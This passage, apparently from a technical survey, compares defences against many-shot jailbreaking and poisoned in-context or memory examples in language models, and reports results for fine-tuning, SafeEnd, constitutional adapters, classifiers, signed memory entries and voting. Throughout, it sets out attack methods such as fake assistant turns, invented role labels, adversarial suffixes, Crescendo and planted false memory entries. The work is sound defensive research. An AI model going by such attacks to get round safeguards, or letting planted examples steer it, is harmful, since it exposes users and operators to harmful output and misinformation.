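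Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did measure slopes. Panickssery had also worked on the original study by Anil and colleagues. The two researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples, which included three kinds of material:

- **Attacks with a good ending.** Between 8 and 65 exchanges showed an assistant insulting users or answering harmful questions, and then the real assistant replied properly.
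- **Ordinary conversations**, to preserve the model's normal behaviour.
- **Number sequences to continue**, to preserve its ability to learn from a prompt.

They combined this with input sanitisation, in which the company running the model removes genuine role markers from the user's text. Then the attacker can no longer make invented replies look like real assistant messages and has to make up substitute labels. Half of the training attacks used such substitutes, in many variations.

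The table shows results on four sets of attacks. Training used other examples from set A and the insult set, but none from sets B and C. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the NLL per token when the number of examples doubles, so a negative slope means the attack gets stronger. The lower rows show how often two other language models, on average, judged the replies appropriate after 48 examples (28 for set C).

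| | Harmful questions, set A | Harmful questions, set B | Harmful questions, set C | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, sanitisation only | −0.022 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.013 |
| Slope, fine-tuning only | −0.011 | +0.010 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Slope, both | −0.013 | +0.003 | +0.001 | +0.005 |
| Appropriate replies, no defence | 55% | 71% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| Appropriate replies, sanitisation only | 99% | 100% | 100% | 36.5% |
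| Appropriate replies, fine-tuning only | 98% | 99% | 96% | 98.5% |
| Appropriate replies, both | 97.5% | 100% | 99.5% | 98.5% |

Sanitisation made the slopes less steep on the three sets of harmful questions but made no difference to the slope on the insults. Fine-tuning made the slope flat or slightly positive on every set except A.

The first row of percentages is also relevant to Meta's claim, because Meta had already trained the undefended model. That model insulted users almost every time after 48 examples. Meta's training may not have covered harmless questions with abusive answers, but the model also failed on many harmful questions.

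Ackerman and Panickssery found few side effects. On a benchmark of 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look harmful, the fine-tuned model wrongly refused significantly fewer harmless requests than the original and refused harmful ones at least as often. They tested ordinary in-context learning by giving the fine-tuned model up to 64 examples, without instructions, in which strings of ones and zeros became strings of the words "odd" and "even", and it did as well as the original. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a general conversation test, which was not significantly different from the original's 7.85. In long, friendly conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies by more than two to one. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to style and expect more varied training conversations to fix it.

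The protection may still run out on set A. Harmful answers to these questions seemed to begin when the NLL per token fell to about 1, where its logarithm is 0. With both defences, the fitted line starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.013 with each doubling, so after eight doublings:

log(NLL per token) = 0.10 − 0.013 × 8 ≈ 0

Eight doublings make 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery say this is four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. However, Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. An attack of 256 examples would therefore fit, but nobody in this study tried one.

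### Why the studies disagree

The lengths of the attacks may explain much of the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on at most 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery tested on at most 48, which was within their training range. Their flat slopes on sets B and C show that the defence carried over to new questions, but they did not test whether it carried over to attacks longer than those in training. They note that if it did not, training on longer attacks might solve the problem.

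They attribute the fine-tuned model's generalisation to the variety of role labels in its training data. Without the made-up labels, they report, the model did not generalise beyond its training set. Seeing many different labels may have taught it to distrust any conversation pasted into a user's message, whatever the format. They suspect the original model resisted sanitised attacks partly because it was too weak to work out what unfamiliar labels meant. A stronger model could probably understand them, which would make sanitisation less useful and fine-tuning more important.

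A flatter line on a log-log plot doesn't necessarily mean slower learning. Suppose each example doubles the odds of a one-word harmful answer before and after training, and that training lowers only the starting odds. The table shows a power law with no floor, fitted to the results for one and eight examples.

| Starting odds against the harmful answer | NLL with 1 example | NLL with 8 examples | Apparent exponent | Examples needed for even odds |
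|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.66 | 10 |
| 10 million to 1 | 15.4 | 10.6 | 0.18 | 23 |

The exponent seems to fall by almost three quarters, although the model learns just as fast as before and the attacker needs only 13 more examples. This effect could explain some of the flattening on set A, but not the flat and positive slopes on the other sets, because under this law a lower prior alone never stops examples from helping the attacker. On those sets the model seems to have learned something new, perhaps that a long run of bad replies is a reason to refuse.

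Anil and colleagues found that training raised the intercept and left the exponent unchanged. The same calculation shows that, under the simple Bayesian law, a change in the prior alone should also have lowered the exponent. Both findings imply that training delays the attack, but they can't both describe the same training exactly.

### Short attacks as training for long ones

Long attacks take a lot of compute to generate and train on, so it would be useful if training a model against short attacks also protected it from long ones. Anwar and colleagues found some evidence that it does in small GPT-2-style models, which learn linear regression from 40 examples in the prompt. They used adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for attacks on the current model and trains it to answer correctly despite them.

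Models trained against attacks that altered three examples also became much harder to manipulate when seven were altered. Adversarially fine-tuning a finished model worked about as well as training it adversarially from the start, and took a fifth as many adversarial steps. Training against altered inputs reduced accuracy on clean prompts only a little, while training against altered labels reduced it somewhat more. Each kind of training gave only modest protection against the other kind of attack.

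Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, derived a rule for how far such protection extends. They analysed a model with one linear attention layer, also trained on regression, with *N* ordinary examples followed by altered ones. If *M*_train is the number of altered examples in training and *M*_test the number in the attack, the error is at most:

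terms that don't depend on the attack + *c* × *N*² × *M*_test² / *M*_train⁴

Here *c* is a constant. If the real attacks become 100 times as long, *M*_test² grows 10,000-fold, but making the training attacks 10 times as long cancels this out. The length of the training attacks therefore only has to grow as the square root of the length of the real attacks.

Fu and colleagues tested the rule on five language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using adversarial suffixes instead of demonstrations. Training on suffixes of 20 tokens reduced the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. When training and testing used the same search method, success rates rose with √*M*_test/*M*_train on all five models, as the theory predicts. With other search methods, the pattern appeared on only some models. Training on 20-token suffixes also halved the success rate of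 PAIR, an attack that needs no suffix, from 84% to 42% on one model, and training on longer suffixes did not reduce it further.

Neither result transfers easily to many-shot jailbreaking. In the seven-example attack, Anwar and colleagues left 33 of the 40 examples unaltered, so the model could still find the correct rule in the prompt. The proof by Fu and colleagues also assumes that the altered examples don't greatly outnumber the ordinary ones. In a many-shot attack, every example is harmful, so the right behaviour has to come from the model's training. Experiments by Anil and colleagues give another reason for doubt. If the square-root rule held for demonstrations with similar constants, training on 10 examples should have been ample for attacks with 30, but the exponent did not change.

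### Removing only the harmful learning

A model that learned nothing from its prompt would be safe from these attacks but much less useful. The best evidence that training can block harmful examples without blocking useful ones is the odd-and-even test, which Ackerman and Panickssery's model passed while resisting harmful examples. But nothing in that test resembles an attack, and the training data included number puzzles meant to preserve this skill. A harder test would use legitimate tasks with unpleasant content. For example, a moderator might give the model 50 abusive messages with severity ratings and ask it to rate another. The model would have to learn from the rated messages without imitating them or refusing the task.

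More direct interventions have failed or had side effects. Ackerman and Panickssery tried activation steering to help the model tell its own words from a user's. Weak steering did nothing, and strong steering disrupted ordinary in-context learning along with the attack. Adding the steering directions during fine-tuning, so that the model could learn to use them, didn't reliably work better than fine-tuning alone. They also trained the model to predict the fake assistant's replies as well as the proper reply at the end, hoping to sharpen the difference between them. This flattened the slopes remarkably well, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour.

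Training against harmful examples can also leave a model vulnerable to other attacks. Kim and colleagues built jailbreaks from repeated harmless examples, so training a model to resist harmful demonstrations would not have addressed them. More general training might cover such cases better. Zaremba and colleagues, for instance, found that longer reasoning helped without any adversarial training on the tasks they studied.

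Selective training is even harder for poisoned labels. A developer can teach a model to recognise instructions for making a weapon wherever they appear, but a complaint labelled "positive" isn't harmful in itself. A researcher might use that label to mark reviews that contain useful criticism, and would want the model to follow it. Symbol tuning partly restores the ability to follow such labels. The attacker's prompt and the researcher's could be identical, in which case no change to the weights could make the model follow one and reject the other.

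## Defending through the prompt and the surrounding system

Defences outside the weights can use information that isn't in the prompt, such as where its examples came from. A developer may know that a colleague wrote one set of examples and that an identical set came from an unknown account, but the model receives the same text in both cases. These defences can also add text to the prompt, adjust the model's hidden states as it runs, or check its inputs and outputs.

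### Adding a warning or a refusal

Anil and colleagues tested two ways of defending Claude 2.0 by adding text to the prompt. The first put 20 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, before the attack. The second put a warning before the attack and a short reminder after the final question. The warning said that the question might be a trick and that the model could refuse, but also that the question might be harmless. Against prompts with 205 harmful examples, the refusals lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, while the warning and reminder lowered it to 2%.

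More refusals might have worked better, but Anil and colleagues considered it impractical to adjust a defence to the length of each attack. They did not test the two halves of the warning separately or measure its effect on ordinary requests.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* proposes SafeEnd, which adds one exchange after the attacker's question, in which a user asks how to bypass security checks and the assistant declines. The table shows how often many-shot attacks succeeded on HarmBench requests.

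| Model | No defence | Ten refusals in the prompt | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% |

The first column may overstate the benefit. The table is supposed to show attacks with 32 examples, but elsewhere the paper gives 63.5% as Llama's peak rate, reached with 64 examples, and 22.0% as Qwen's rate with 32. Attack success rates under SafeEnd stayed about as low with 256 examples. SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over several turns, from 46–77% to zero on all four models.

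The side effects were small. On two sets of harmless requests, Llama's refusal rates rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2%. Across seven benchmarks of general ability and long-document reading, no model lost more than 0.7 points. None of these tests focused on learning a new task from a long list of harmless examples.

### Why the last position matters

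Chen and colleagues say that SafeEnd corrects the model's representation of the harmful question, which the attacker's examples have pushed towards the harmless side. But in these models, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so text that comes after the question can't change any hidden state within it. It can affect only later positions, including the last one, where the model chooses the first word of its reply. The paper reports no measurements of hidden states with SafeEnd in place.

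The refusal's position made a large difference. On Llama, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal before the harmful examples, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Under the simple Bayesian law, the refusal would only add one more piece of evidence to a running total, so its position would not matter.

A simpler explanation is that the model begins its reply just after reading a refusal, which makes another refusal more likely. The model still answered harmless questions, so it wasn't copying blindly. Researchers could learn more by replacing the refusal with a harmless exchange of the same length, or with a one-sentence reminder. If the reminder worked equally well, the refusal would be acting more like an instruction than an example. The warning that Anil and colleagues tested also ended with a reminder after the question, and the refusals they placed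 before the attack did little.

An attacker who knew about the closing text could tell the model in advance to disregard it. Neither paper tested this.

### Intervening at every token

A system prompt has the opposite problem because it comes first. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, placed up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between a system prompt and a jailbreak. On Qwen3.5-4B, the protection provided by a safety prompt shrank as the filler grew, until the model did worse than it did with the same filler and no system prompt. Interventions that acted at every token kept working.

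To build these interventions, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents based on the constitution that Anthropic wrote to set out Claude's values. The documents showed an AI behaving well in difficult situations, and none contained a jailbreak. A second set, based on a handbook about careful work, had no ethical content. Lowet and Kurzeja trained a small add-on on each set and used the difference between them, so that shared effects such as writing style would cancel out. One version changes the hidden state *h* at each token:

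change in *h* = *α* × [*f*₁(*h*) − *f*₂(*h*)]

*f*(*h*) = max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*) × *v*

Here *f*₁ comes from the constitution documents and *f*₂ from the handbook documents. Each has its own learned direction *v*, and its own *w* and *b*, which determine how strongly a given hidden state activates it. The operator chooses the overall strength, *α*. A second version, a low-rank adapter, instead makes a small, removable change to the weights, so it only partly counts as a defence that leaves them unchanged.

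Crescendo succeeded against the undefended model 99% of the time. The low-rank version cut this by 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the training run, compared with 3 points for a safety system prompt. Even in the best run, the attack still worked about two thirds of the time. At normal strength, both versions increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points and lowered scores on coding and tool use. An operator could use a low strength for most users and raise it for suspicious sessions.

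The long-context test used harmless filler, so it doesn't show that these interventions would resist hundreds of harmful examples. The evidence that they preserve ordinary in-context learning is only indirect. Scores on school mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt barely changed, but a model can solve such questions without learning much from the examples.

### Classifiers and limits on the prompt

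A provider can also run a classifier, a separate program that judges whether a prompt or a reply is harmful and can stop the exchange. An input classifier has to recognise the attack, which is difficult when the prompt is mostly harmless or meaningless text, as in some of Kim and colleagues' jailbreaks. An output classifier only has to recognise a harmful answer, however the attacker obtained it.

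Developers of leading models describe using such checks. Lowet and Kurzeja cite two papers from 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by researchers at Anthropic, and *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, by researchers at Google. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, so it needs no second language model.

Because attacks are rare, a classifier with even a small false-alarm rate can block many more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a classifier catches 95% of attacks but also blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it stops 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests. To block no more harmless requests than attacks, it would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.01%.

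Output checks work best when the defender knows exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that searched each reply for known secrets. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the comparison eventually failed. The filter used a short list of exact strings, and no prompt could change what it searched for. No list of exact strings can cover harmful advice, so a classifier has to detect it by meaning and will sometimes be wrong.

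A guard model can also pass its findings to the main model instead of blocking the request. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that stops clearly dangerous prompts and adds a risk report to the rest. One version reads the prompt once, while a slower version uses tools to gather evidence from long or disguised prompts. Both lowered attack success rates in the researchers' tests. However, the report goes before the user's text, where SafeEnd's refusal was least effective, so it may have less influence when the prompt is very long.

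Limiting prompt length would stop the longest attacks, but the limit would have to be severe. A limit of roughly 5,400 tokens, about 0.5% of a 1-million-token context window, would have held an attacker on Claude 2.0 to 16 examples, at which success rates on harmful requests stayed below 6%. Such a limit would rule out most long documents and legitimate many-shot prompts, and it would not have stopped the insult attack, which needed only about 8 examples.

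A provider could stop users from supplying invented assistant messages, as consumer chat services did when Anil and colleagues tested the attack. But this would also block legitimate demonstrations, and an attacker could still type the same exchanges into an ordinary message under different labels. Removing fake role markers from user text, as Ackerman and Panickssery did, is less disruptive.

### Checking where examples come from

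None of these checks would detect a complaint labelled "positive" in the restaurant's example pool, because neither the complaint nor the resulting answer looks dangerous. A developer can instead check who wrote the example.

In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) proposes signing every entry in an agent's memory. When the agent saves an entry, a server uses a secret key to calculate a code from the text, the session and the time. The agent later ignores any entry without a valid code. In tests with questions about an invented company's policies, false entries written directly to the database misled the undefended agent 93% to 100% of the time, but never misled the agent when entries were signed. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 90%.

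A signature proves where an entry came from but not whether it is true. If an employee plants a false policy by talking to the agent, the entry still gets a valid signature, and signing alone gave almost no protection against this. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes a similar problem in coding agents that write malicious skills into their own libraries. The agent is the legitimate author, so an origin check approves the skill. Scanning the code wasn't reliable either, since changing only the line that sent data out reduced one scanner's detection rate from 85% to 7%.

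### Filtering and outnumbering bad examples

Filters look for examples that seem out of place. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. Text on some subjects has high perplexity even when the labels are correct, so the method compares each example only with others of similar meaning and favours those with relatively low perplexity. This assumes that most examples in each group are correct, so an attacker who plants a cluster of similar false examples could make a correct one look out of place.

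Small edits can also defeat filters. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a program that reranks retrieved text and pushes injected passages down the list. Attackers recovered most of their success by editing about 1% of the characters.

Sharma argues that no filter that looks only at an entry's content can guarantee safety. To prove this, Sharma considers a fluent, relevant entry with a false claim added and concludes that any such filter must let it through. The argument holds for filters that test relevance or fluency, but not for one that compares the claim with a trusted record. Such a record may exist for company policies, but someone would have to read a restaurant review to check its sentiment.

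Ren and colleagues' method, ICLShield, adds clean examples to the prompt instead of removing poisoned ones. It chooses half of them for their similarity to the suspect demonstrations, which may contain the trigger, and half because the model already labels them correctly with high confidence. Across 11 open models, ICLShield outperformed existing defences by an average of 26%. Those defences included removing unlikely words and translating the text into another language and back to disrupt triggers.

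In the earlier backdoor calculation, three poisoned examples made the odds 7 to 1 in favour of the hidden rule over the real task. A clean example without the trigger doesn't change these odds if both rules predict the same label. If a correctly labelled example contains the trigger and the hidden rule predicts the wrong label, it multiplies the odds of the real task by 19, making them nearly 3 to 1 in its favour. But the defender doesn't know the trigger, so selecting examples by similarity can only improve the chances of finding such an example. The method also needs a trusted set of examples, and a developer with a large enough set could use it instead of the suspect pool.

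### Voting over groups of examples

Voting limits how much damage each example can do. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes defences against poisoned training data that train several models on separate parts of a dataset and take a majority vote, so that a few bad examples can corrupt only a few of the models. A developer can apply the same idea to prompts without training anything, by running the same model several times with different examples and taking the majority answer.

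Suppose the restaurant divides 72 examples into nine groups of eight, asks the model to label a new review once with each group, and takes the majority vote. If two of the examples are poisoned, they can change at most two of the nine votes, or one if they are in the same group.

| Correct votes from the seven clean groups | Worst possible result | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 to 2 | Correct |
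| 6 | 6 to 3 | Correct |
| 5 | 5 to 4 | Correct |
| 4 | 4 to 5 | Wrong |

The developer doesn't need to know which groups are clean. If one answer wins by 7 to 2 or more, two poisoned examples could not have decided the result, because reversing two votes would still leave a 5 to 4 majority. They could have decided a 6 to 3 result. The guarantee for a 7 to 2 vote holds whatever the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows about the vote, but it covers only two poisoned examples. The majority can also be wrong without an attacker, since the model makes mistakes of its own.

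*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to retrieved passages. Its system, RobustRAG, separates the passages into groups, generates an answer from each group and combines the results. Free-form answers are harder to count than labels because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords across the answers, and another combines the groups' probabilities for each next token.

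On a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for the ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, it could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of passages (one in ten, in most tests). The remaining correct answers might also survive an attack, but the method can't prove it. In tests with real attacks, the attacks' success rates fell from over 90% to about 10%.

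Voting fails if the attacker controls most of what the software retrieves. In the earlier restaurant example, five of the eight retrieved reviews were poisoned, so with one review in each group, the attacker would win by 5 to 3. RobustRAG is designed for search engines, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results.

Sharma uses random subsets instead of separate groups to limit the harm from signed false entries. The agent retrieves 20 candidates and answers five times, each time using five candidates drawn at random from the 20. If one candidate is false, each draw has a 25% chance of including it, and the chance that it appears in at least three of the five draws is 10.4%. The table compares this limit with the one from randomly splitting the same 20 candidates into five separate groups of four.

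| False entries among 20 candidates | Chance that most of five random draws contain one | Chance that most of five separate groups contain one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 56% |

Separate groups do better in each case because a false entry can appear in only one group but in several random draws. Sharma objects that a persistent attacker could put an entry in every group, but an attacker with that many entries would also reach most of the random draws.

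One signed false entry misled Sharma's agent 8.0% of the time when there were 20 legitimate entries, and 37.8% of the time when there were ten. Three false entries alongside ten legitimate ones misled it 92.7% of the time. Voting also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. The method also relies on another model to label each answer as correct, malicious or neither before counting the votes. A real system would rarely know enough to do this, and if it did, it could discard the malicious answers without a vote.

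Voting can work in practice even when an attack exceeds what a guarantee covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested 20 small models, each trained on a separate part of a dataset of human preferences. An attacker had altered 10% of the dataset. With the less random of two settings, the attack succeeded 9% to 36% of the time against a single model, depending on the attack's target, and less than 2% of the time when the 20 models voted.

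### Two views, two sets of defences

The natural defences against poisoning through demonstrations are to trace where the examples came from, remove bad ones and limit the influence of the rest, whereas treating the attack as evasion suggests recognising hostile inputs, making the model more resistant to them and blocking harmful output. Chen and colleagues designed SafeEnd as a corrective training example, which fits the poisoning view, but its dependence on position makes it look more like a last-minute instruction.

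| Defence | View | Cost | Effect on ordinary use | Attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before and after | Evasion | A few extra sentences | Unknown | No test |
| SafeEnd | Poisoning, in theory | About 0.05 seconds per request | Very small losses | Some attacks reacted to the model's replies, but none targeted the defence |
| Constitutional adapters | Evasion | Training, and control of the running model | 10 to 18 points more refusals | Same as for SafeEnd |
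| Classifiers | Evasion | An extra check on each request | False alarms | The attacker can search for wording that passes |
| Length limits | Evasion | Almost none | No long documents or long lists of examples | The attacker can use fewer, stronger examples |
| Signed entries | Poisoning | Protecting a secret key | No loss in Sharma's test | Outsiders can't forge entries, but insiders get valid signatures |
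| Filtering examples | Poisoning | Scoring every example | May discard unusual but correct examples | Small edits or clusters can defeat it |
| Voting | Poisoning | One model run per group | Each run learns from fewer examples | Guaranteed up to a fixed number of bad examples |

Voting is no better than an origin check at stopping someone from jailbreaking a private session, because every group contains only harmful examples. The evasion defences can help with this, but they miss wrong labels that look harmless. An application that accepts long prompts from users and also retrieves saved examples therefore needs both kinds of defence.

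Combining defences makes adaptive testing more important, because an attacker needs only one route that still works. Researchers usually test defences against a fixed attacker. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, this measures whether a defence meets its specification, not how robust it is. A stronger test of SafeEnd would let the attacker see the closing refusal and rewrite the harmful examples to counter it. A similar test of voting would let the attacker choose which examples to poison and how to get them retrieved.
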